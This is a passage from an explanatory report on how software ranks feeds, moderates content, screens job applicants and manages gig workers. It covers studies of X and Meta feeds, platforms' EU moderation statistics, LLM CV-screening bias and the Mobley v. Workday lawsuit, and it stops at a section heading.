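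One recent change shows how much can depend on that choice. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, because angry replies brought them more of the same. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that X had responded by giving the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The blogger's reading of the code suggests a smaller boost, with the software adding 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes it four times as large. That would still put the allotment photo well ahead of the complaint if its author and the viewer follow each other, because its score would rise to 0.5 × 0.20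 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.30. The reduction in ragebait is Bier's own figure for a change his company made, and outsiders would need data from before and after the change to check it.

Platforms often adjust their ranking weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted when Twitter first published ranking code in 2023. Platforms can also sell a better rank. Under the 2023 code, a paid subscription could double an author's score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple it among followers, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

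### When a human editor does better

A newspaper's front page is a top-$k$ list too, and an editor used to decide what went on it. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) ran a field experiment on a news site to test what happens when software takes over this job. They compared clicks on stories an editor had selected with clicks on stories an algorithm had picked for each reader.

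The algorithm did better on average, but its advantage depended on the data it had about the reader. Claussen, Peukert and Sen reported in a 2021 version of *The Editor and the Algorithm* that data about the individual helped much more than data about readers in general, though each extra piece soon helped less. Readers whose habits were close to the average also responded more to the recommendations. An algorithm that learns from other readers' behaviour has less relevant data when someone's tastes are unusual.

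In *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2020), a version from the year before, the editor outperformed the algorithm when the site had little data on the reader and when news was breaking. In its account of the work, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy explained the second result by pointing out that an unexpected story has hardly any click history for the algorithm to learn from, whereas an editor can recognise at once that it is important.

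The researchers estimated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. They tested only one algorithm and warned that the findings may apply only to news sites funded by advertising. Measuring clicks also favours the algorithm. An editor who leads with a dull but important story about pension law, knowing that few people will open it, has done the job properly but would score badly.

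Facebook had already tried removing its editors, but without running an experiment. Its "Trending" box listed popular news topics, which contractors chose from software suggestions and described briefly. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims that the contractors had suppressed conservative news. Facebook dismissed the contractors that August and gave the software a larger role, though it kept some staff to check that topics referred to real events. Within days the box promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. One mistake is weak evidence about the average quality of the two systems, but this one is consistent with the later experiment, since it involved a sudden story for which popularity was a poor guide.

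### What happens when the ranking is switched off

Researchers can measure how a feed algorithm affects people by randomly giving some of them a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test, run with Meta around the 2020 American election. The researchers moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months.

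These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, while on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

So ranking changed who got seen, even though viewers' opinions did not change. The study is weaker evidence that feeds don't influence opinion, because most participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before the researchers removed it, and three months may be too short to undo any effect. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had also made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, so the algorithmic feed in the comparison was not the usual one.

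A later experiment on X tested the switch in both directions and got a different result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views became more conservative on some subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. The researchers argue that this is because the algorithm had already led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If that is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the Meta study did, could miss an effect that had already happened. Even on X, neither switch had a significant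 effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other side.

Changing the ranking of posts changed users' hostility towards the opposing party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in people's X feeds, and tested it on 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Seeing more or fewer of these posts shifted the volunteers' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, but the trial was short and the volunteers were still using the same platform.

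Together, the experiments give strong evidence that ranking affects how long people stay and what they see. Its effect on what they believe seems to vary with the platform, the period and the direction of the change.

### Don't users still choose?

People don't have to follow the order of a ranked list. A recruiter can start at the bottom, and an X user can scroll further, search for something else or switch to the "Following" feed. On this view, ranking is only advice, and the person reading the list decides.

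Researchers can test whether position itself affects what people choose by changing the order of items without changing the items. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) did this with students' search results in *In Google We Trust* and tracked the students' eye movements. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the researchers had put less relevant results there. They apparently took a high position as evidence of quality.

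*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) gives a more precise answer, using data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Customers were more likely to click on a hotel and look at its details if it was higher on the list. Once they had clicked, position made no difference to whether they booked. They seem to have chosen on the merits, but only among the hotels they had looked at. This supports the objection for items near the top of a list but undermines it for those near the bottom. A recruiter may judge the 100 applications on the desk carefully and independently, but never read the other 1,900.

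A further difficulty on social media is that the software responds to each choice by showing more of the same. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, asked them about their personal values, and compared their answers with the posts in their two feeds. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow tended to match their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

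The researchers trace much of this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) states the finding too broadly when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying caused the mismatch, and X has since changed its ranking. Even so, people who choose to argue with a post are probably not also choosing to see more like it.

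In many cases the objection is also about the wrong person, because it concerns the freedom of whoever reads the list. The applicant ranked 1,400th didn't choose the weights, can't see the list, and will probably hear only that someone else got the job.

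## How much content moderation happens without a person?

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules about what people may post, and it can include removing a post or closing its author's account. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the moderation decisions that the eight largest social networks in the EU reported for the second half of 2025. According to the platforms' own labels, software made at least 24% of these decisions with no human involvement. The real share is probably much higher, because Facebook and Instagram made more than a third of the decisions and labelled none of theirs as fully automated.

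### From upload to removal

Platforms usually start by comparing a new upload with material they have already judged. Software turns the image or video into a short code, called a *hash*, which stays nearly the same if someone resizes it or trims its edges. If the hash is close enough to one in a bank of banned items, the software removes the upload. Matching takes little computing power and works well on copies, but it can't detect banned material that isn't already in the bank.

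Posts that don't match go to classifiers, which score them, and the platform uses two thresholds to sort them. For example, a platform might receive a million posts a day, remove those that score 0.9 or more, and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to human reviewers. If it removes 800 posts and sends 2,000 to reviewers, the other 997,200 stay up without anyone at the platform looking at them.

If the platform has only enough reviewers for 1,500 posts a day, it can let the other 500 wait, or it can narrow the band. Raising the bottom to 0.7 leaves more doubtful posts up, while lowering the top to 0.8 lets software remove more of them without review. The number of reviewers therefore affects how many decisions software makes alone, even if the classifiers don't change.

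A post below the band may still reach a reviewer if a user reports it. In January 2025 Meta decided to rely more on user reports. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the company reset its automated systems to concentrate on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and to leave lesser ones until a user complained. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* noted that Meta's next enforcement figures showed fewer removals and a small rise in bullying and harassment and in violent and graphic content.

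### What language models changed

Older classifiers often misclassify satire and slang newer than their training examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on so much text that they can often work out an unfamiliar phrase from the words around it. Meta began testing moderation tools built on these models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

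Meta (2026) said in March that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It also said the new systems can adapt to regional code words and emoji. They can also combine clues that look harmless separately. In one of Meta's examples, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. A human reviewer might have passed each of these actions, but the system detected the account theft.

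Meta also said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. That would be a large improvement, but Meta chose which tests to publish and gave no absolute numbers. If the review teams caught a tenth of this material, for example, the systems would still miss four-fifths.

Language models now also review some of the posts that used to go to human reviewers. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that language models have replaced roughly half of Meta's human review requests. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. A post that one program flags as uncertain may therefore go to a second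 program, and "sent for review" at Meta often no longer means that a person will look at the post.

Meta says the models have reduced errors by 13%, based on tests it has run since March. An anonymous employee told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts or quietly limit their reach, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the tests are unpublished and the employee is unnamed.

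The models were trained on past decisions by human reviewers, so they may have learned the reviewers' mistakes too. Meta will also need people to keep making new decisions, because the rules and slang will change.

### What platforms tell the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms to issue a *statement of reasons* when they restrict content or an account. Large platforms send these statements to a public database. Each statement records whether the platform used automation to find the item and to decide what to do about it. Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630.27 million statements from the eight networks for the half-year. The table shows the five networks whose labels they describe most clearly.

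| Platform | Statements (millions) | What the platform declared |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 | No decision fully automated |
| TikTok | 169.25 | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169.07 | 99% found manually, then decided with partial automation |
| Instagram | 53.17 | No decision fully automated |
| X | 0.22 | Almost every decision manual |

TikTok's 91% is about 154 million decisions, which gives the 24% figure. Most of the remaining labels are hard to believe.

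Large platforms must also publish summary reports on their moderation, and Meta's described extensive automated moderation on Facebook and Instagram. When Trujillo and colleagues counted partial and full automation together, Facebook's statements roughly matched its report. So the contradiction seems to come from Meta labelling as "partially automated" in its statements what it calls automated in its reports. Meta may be counting human work at another stage, such as a reviewer's earlier judgement of a video in a bank, but the data can't confirm this. The Al-Shifa removal, which no human reviewed even on appeal, would ordinarily be considered fully automated.

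X declared nearly all its moderation decisions manual, yet it took practically all of them on the day the post appeared, which the researchers call implausible. X also published accuracy figures for its automated moderation, so it clearly uses some. Its statements in the database cover only illegal content, almost all of it listed as synthetic media. Its summary report lists another 20.87 million actions that X took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, none of which appear in the database. X's claim that its decisions are almost entirely manual therefore covers only about 1% of its moderation.

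Pinterest claims very high levels of full automation in its own report, but its statements imply that people found more than 900,000 items a day without software. YouTube and LinkedIn also reported much more automation in their summaries than in their statements.

Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) had already described the mismatches at Meta and X in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from 2024 and found that early concerns about the database persisted a year after its launch. The EU has since made platforms use a common template for their summary reports. The European Commission promised in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that this would allow large-scale consistency checks. The template did make such checks possible,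 and all eight platforms failed them to some degree. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which of a platform's two accounts was more accurate, or why they differed.

### How Facebook can be 100% accurate and miss half the violations

The new template also covers how well the automated systems perform. These figures are the platforms' own, rounded to at most three decimal places.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
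|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.002 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave an ordinary post alone. Nearly all posts are ordinary, so software can be highly accurate without catching any that break the rules. If 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, software that never removes anything is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero.

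The three measures are connected. If $v$ is the share of tested items that break the rules, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - v\left[(1-\text{recall}) + \text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets counts misses and the second counts wrongful removals. For Facebook, the expression in brackets equals about 0.50, so accuracy can round to 1.00 only if at most about 1% of the tested items broke the rules. Facebook's system missed 48% of the items that broke the rules, but those items were so rare that the misses hardly affected its accuracy.

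YouTube's figures for user content are an even better example of why high accuracy can be misleading. The figures are consistent with each other if about 1.1% of the tested items broke the rules, in which case a system that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. The unrounded recall of 0.0015 would mean that YouTube's software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations. That is so far below the almost perfect recall for advertisements that YouTube may have counted something different in the two cases.

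For TikTok, the same formula implies that about 96% of the tested items broke the rules. These implied shares would be rough if the platforms averaged results from different countries or languages, but the gap between 1% and 96% is too big to be due to rounding. TikTok's accuracy of 0.918 and Facebook's 1.00 come from quite different tests, so the lower number doesn't mean that TikTok's software is worse.

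Precision and recall are more useful because they can be turned into numbers of people and posts. If 0.1% of 1 billion posts broke the rules, there would be 1 million violating posts. With TikTok's recall of 0.938, the software would remove 938,000 of them and miss 62,000. With TikTok's precision of 0.976, those 938,000 would be 97.6% of all removals, so the software would remove about 961,000 posts in total, including about 23,000 that broke no rule. That is about 85,000 errors in 1 billion posts, an accuracy of 99.99%.

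For someone who follows the rules, the chance that the software wrongly removes any one post is about 1 in 43,000. If mistakes were random, someone who publishes 1,000 posts a year would have roughly a 2% chance of losing at least one. They probably aren't random, because someone who often posts about war or sexual health will come much closer to the threshold than someone who posts about baking.

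In the same example, Facebook's precision and recall would give nearly the same number of wrongful removals, about 22,000, but 480,000 misses. Recall may be low because the company chose a high threshold, not because the software is badly made. Meta said in January 2025 that it was doing roughly this.

The figure of 62,000 misses is probably too low. A set in which 96% of items break the rules can't be a random sample of TikTok's uploads. It more likely consists of videos that users or software had already flagged, so recall measured on it would leave out every violating video that was never flagged. TikTok could get a better estimate by having people review a random sample of all uploads, but at 1 violation per 1,000 videos, they would have to watch about a million to find 1,000 violations.

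EU rules also require these figures for each of the 24 official languages, since software that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram supplied figures for all 24 languages, and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, which are a poor guide to how the software handles a language spoken in several countries or only by a minority in one.

### Who has lost the work

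Meta said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement as the new systems took over. Firms such as Accenture employ many of the people who review posts for Meta, so much of the job loss doesn't appear in Meta's own headcount. The Decoder reports that the change is already leading to layoffs, especially among contractors. The Financial Times reported that Meta expects to save billions a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality.

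The 90% figure for moderation is a plan, and Meta recently abandoned a similar plan to replace staff more widely with AI, which is a reason for some caution. In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, Paul (2026) reports that executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but cancelled planning for a second round in November, amid a staff revolt and internal data suggesting that AI agents were not delivering the expected gains. That plan concerned employees in general, not moderators in particular. Moderation may well be easier to automate, because reviewing posts is a narrower task than most office jobs and there are millions of past decisions to learn from.

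TikTok announced in July 2026 that it would cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department that includes moderation. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok had already cut moderators in Singapore in several rounds, and that the company said it was adopting "the latest technological innovations". But TikTok also mentioned "business partnerships", so some of the Dublin work may go to cheaper workers at other firms instead of to software.

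There is less evidence on YouTube. The company told the EU that it had 6,024 moderators whose work did not depend on language, but did not explain what they do. A single count can't show whether software has replaced any moderators. YouTube's reports do show that most of its enforcement happens without a person, since it claimed high levels of full automation for both user content and advertisements.

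### Wrongful bans

Users have complained this year that Meta's software closed their Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. Press reports in July described people who could appeal only through more AI. Four months earlier, Meta had said that people would keep a key role in the "highest risk and most critical decisions", and had given appeals against disabled accounts as an example. Both the reports and Meta's statement could be true if people handle some of these appeals and software handles the rest. The complaints don't prove that the new language models caused the bans, because the older systems made mistakes too.

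A small error rate could produce many wrongful bans. About 75% of Facebook's statements to the EU database and 86% of Instagram's concern accounts, or roughly 184 million statements in six months. That is equal to a third of the two platforms' combined monthly users in the EU, so most of these accounts must have been fakes or duplicates. But if even 1 in 1,000 restrictions was a mistake, Meta wrongly restricted 184,000 accounts in that time.

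The database can't show whether that happened. A statement records that a platform restricted an account, but not whether the restriction was justified, and researchers can't trace a statement to a particular user. If a faulty update made the software ban thousands of honest people in one weekend, the database would look the same as if the software had correctly banned a network of spam accounts.

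### The case for automation

The main argument for automated moderation is the volume of posts. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each of the billion posts in the earlier example, checking them all would take about 347,000 eight-hour shifts. No platform could do that, so without software most violations would stay up until a user complained.

This is a much stronger argument for letting software find violations than for letting it decide about them. In the same example, reviewers could spend thirty seconds on each of the 961,000 posts the software flags in about 1,000 shifts. At that pace, TikTok's 154 million fully automated decisions in the EU would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers. Thirty seconds is not long for a video, but the main obstacle to having people make these decisions is still the cost of employing them.

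The need for speed is harder to meet with human reviewers. A scam can take people's money while it waits for review, and after an attack or a disaster, violent footage arrives faster than any company can hire reviewers. A platform could let software remove these posts immediately and have a person check each removal within a few hours. Software would still make the initial decision, but the check would limit the damage from mistakes.

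The New York Times' *How Facebook Relies on Accenture to Scrub Toxic Content* (2021) described moderators working eight-hour shifts, often reviewing hundreds of posts about suicides, beheadings and sexual acts. Some said they had begun to suffer from depression, anxiety and paranoia. At least one company lets its reviewers blur images or remove the colour to soften the effect, but RMIT notes that a recent Australian study questions whether this works. Meta says technology is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content.

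Sparing reviewers distress is probably the best reason to automate decisions as well as detection, since a person who confirms a removal has to look at the material. This reason is strongest for copies of a video that someone has already judged, because watching it again is distressing and usually adds little. It is weaker for new war footage, such as the Al-Shifa video, where a person had to read the caption.

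### Automating the review of Meta's own products

Meta has also automated much of its review of new features before release. For years, teams of reviewers assessed whether a new feature for Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could violate people's privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Until recently, people did almost all of this work, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), an NPR report published by WYSU.

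Internal documents that NPR saw in May 2025 set out a plan for AI to handle up to 90% of Meta's product risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from the software, which lists the risks it has identified and what the team must do about them before launch. Engadget adds that Meta was considering automated reviews even for risks to young people and for "integrity", which covers violent content and misinformation. A former executive told NPR that less scrutiny meant higher risks, because Meta would be less likely to prevent harm.

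Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This is consistent with the 90% figure if nine in ten product changes are low-risk, and many probably are, since most app updates are small. But if the software uses the questionnaire to pick out the riskier changes, it depends on the product team's answers, which will leave out any danger the team overlooked. A human reviewer could miss the same danger, but could also ask a question that wasn't on the form.

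In October 2025 Meta began laying off people in its risk organisation. Thubron reports in *Meta openly links fresh layoffs to AI-driven automation* that Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for product, told staff the company needed fewer roles there because of the move from manual to automated reviews. Protti said automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, but did not say how many people would lose their jobs.

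## Who hires, pays and dismisses when software manages work?

Meta's risk reviewers lost their jobs because software took over their work. Software can also take over managers' decisions about whom to hire, which tasks to assign, how much to pay workers and whom to dismiss. Companies that sell hiring software usually say that a recruiter still makes the decision. Many workers on taxi and delivery apps have no manager who could make these decisions.

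### From the application form to the recruiter's list

Large employers often begin screening with *knock-out questions*, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country. If an answer breaks one of the employer's rules, the software can send a rejection immediately, and nobody reads the CV. This is the clearest kind of fully automated rejection, and it needs no AI. Automatic rejection makes sense when someone who isn't a nurse applies for a nursing job, but a rule requiring five years' experience will also reject an excellent candidate with four years and eleven months.

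Software then *parses* the CV, sorting its text into fields such as employers, dates and skills. If the software reads a two-column layout in the wrong order, it may leave a job out of the applicant's record, and every later stage will use the faulty record. A recruiter would notice the error only by opening the original CV.

The software then scores the applications. Workday, a large American supplier of HR software, sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the feature extracts the skills listed in the job posting and in the application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports that it can't give a score. The employer can turn the feature off or ignore the ratings. But a recruiter who only has time for the "strong" applications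 will never see the others, just as the hiring manager left 150 amber files unopened.

Some employers add a personality test or an automated interview, in which the applicant answers questions on a screen and software scores the answers. A person may watch the recording later or see only the score. An AI can also conduct the interview as a conversation. In one large field experiment, an AI interviewed applicants this way, and recruiters still made the hiring decisions.

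The recruiter finally gets a list, often ranked by score. Workday's Fetch feature can add to it by searching the employer's past applicants for people who might suit a new vacancy. Past applicants whom Fetch's results leave out get no rejection and miss a chance at a job they may never have heard of.

### How often does software reject people?

Good figures are scarce, and most of those available come from companies that sell hiring products. HireVue, which sells interview software, suggests that seven in ten companies use AI in HR and recruitment, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. That figure could include companies that use AI only to write job adverts. Zinc's survey, in which 37% of British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely, is more relevant to who makes hiring decisions, but it doesn't show how many applicants they rejected.

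In a discrimination lawsuit against it, Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020, a total that includes rejections by people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company added in November 2026 that the plaintiffs had described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed AI features and from nearly 500 that had not.

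If that is right, fewer than a fifth of those employers were using the AI features. Workday chose the comparison to help its defence, and the employers are not a random sample. The comparison also leaves out knock-out questions, which an employer can use without any AI. So AI may account for a small share of automatic rejections even if automatic rejections are very common.

### What happens when a language model reads the CVs

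Employers can also use a language model to screen CVs. Researchers usually test such screeners by changing only the name on a CV and comparing the results. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan did this with more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions, using three models that rank CVs by how closely their text resembles a job description. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11%.

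Later studies of chat models found biases in different directions. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. At a given pass mark, the biases could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A 2-point change is small for one applicant, but across 100,000 applicants it would change the outcome for 2,000 people.

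Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove the bias. The bias returned when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

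A few extra lines in the instructions can change a screener's results, so an employer can't assume that a screener is fair because it passed someone else's test. Screeners can also be biased on grounds other than race or sex, such as which model wrote a CV. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose CVs were written by the employer's screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

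All four studies are simulations, so they show how the models treat CVs but not how often employers follow the models' advice. AI companies have since replaced many of the models.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied through Workday's platform for a customer service job at Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out these allegations, which have not yet gone to trial.

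Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination laws didn't apply to it. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024, ruling that the laws also cover an employer's agents and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools. At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool deliberately screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew, so in Lin's example nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't.

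Lin rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. The claim of *disparate impact* survived, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intends it.

Lin limited the vendor's responsibility to cases where its software does more than apply criteria that the employer chose. Otherwise the software is no different from the employer's own spreadsheet, and Workday isn't liable. This makes the midnight rejection harder to interpret. Its timing is good evidence that nobody read the application, but it can't show whether Workday's AI or Unum's own rule rejected Mobley, because a knock-out question would have worked just as fast.

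In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and didn't recommend them. Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, but Lin pointed out that its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also accepted, for the sake of argument, that the software can't reject anyone without the employer taking some part. The claim could still proceed because it alleges that the AI participates in the decision, not necessarily that it decides alone. Over 15,000 people have joined.

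Workday has kept losing most of the preliminary arguments. In 2025 it tried to exclude applicants whom its HiredScore product had assessed, but Lin ordered it to list the customers that had turned on AI features, the trade news site HR Dive reported. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

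The ruling that attracted the most attention came on 22 June 2026. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that Lin allowed claims under California employment law, even for applicants living in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who argues that software can treat gaps for medical leave as a sign of illness. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the procedures to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added both without her permission.

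Lin has yet to decide whether the plaintiffs can represent the much larger classes they propose, which could include millions of people. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027. ITPro was therefore wrong to describe the June ruling as the go-ahead for a class action.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

To win, the plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. In their motion for class certification, they claim that the gap in rejections for Black applicants is more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and that the gap for women is more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

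Those numbers show that chance is a very unlikely explanation, but not how big the gap is. If two groups each have $n$ applicants, rejection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an average rejection rate $p$, the gap in standard deviations is roughly

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}.$$

Suppose employers reject 80% of applicants overall. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a difference of 18 standard deviations would be a gap of about 32 percentage points in rejection rates. With a million in each group, it would be only about 1 point. The same statistic can therefore describe very different effects of the software, though even a 1-point gap could affect thousands of people.

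Even a large gap wouldn't prove that the software caused it. The groups may have applied for different jobs, or recruiters may have treated them differently after seeing the ratings. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. That is a serious weakness in the claim joined by 15,000 people. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of those people.

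Workday mainly argues that employers decide. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says customers choose whether to turn on each feature and how to configure it. If so, a court would have to examine each employer, perhaps each vacancy, instead of settling the question for everyone. Workday says most of its customers have never used the feature that compares skills, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

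Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, compares this with a 2024 case in which Air Canada argued that its customer-service chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice. Air Canada blamed the software, Workday points to the people who use it, and Montgomery regards both as ways for an institution to avoid responsibility. That is a little unfair to Workday, whose customers do control the settings. But applicants usually can't see those settings, so they can't tell whether to blame the vendor or the employer.

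### How an app gives out work and sets pay

A taxi app has to match drivers with passengers every few seconds. Sending each passenger the nearest driver can increase the total time drivers spend reaching passengers. Suppose Asha is 2 minutes from the first passenger and 3 from the second, while Ben is 4 minutes from the first and 12 from the second. If the software sends Asha to the first passenger, Ben has to drive 12 minutes to the second, and the two drives take 14 minutes in total. If it swaps them, the total is 7 minutes. Uber's software collects requests for a moment and then looks for the best overall set of matches, a method Uber calls batched matching.

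No dispatcher could do this matching by hand in a large city, and passengers clearly benefit from it. But it also affects who earns money. Gig workers told researchers that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders, according to *EU* (2026), a statement from the campaign group Human Rights Watch. If a courier earns €15 for each hour of actual delivery, waiting 30% of the time reduces real hourly pay to €10.50, and waiting 50% of the time reduces it to €7.50. Whoever designs the matching software therefore influences hourly pay, even if the price of a delivery stays the same.

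Software can also set a separate price for each job. Under a fixed formula, a driver might get a known rate per mile and per minute, and the company might keep a fixed percentage. With *dynamic pricing*, software sets what the passenger pays and what the driver gets for each trip, and the company's share varies. The driver sees an offer and has a few seconds to accept it.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. On a £20 fare, that rise in the median would reduce the driver's share from £15 to £14.20. Most of the drivers also earned less per hour than before.

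Those drivers had chosen to obtain and share their data, so they may not be typical. Uber disputed the findings. Other things changed over the same period, including the number of drivers competing for work. The study is therefore stronger evidence that drivers could no longer predict Uber's share than that the algorithm alone cut their pay.

Bonuses influence behaviour as a manager's instructions would. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that incentives and ratings pushed them to accept orders they considered unsafe. They were free to refuse, but could lose a bonus if they did.

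### When the app closes the account

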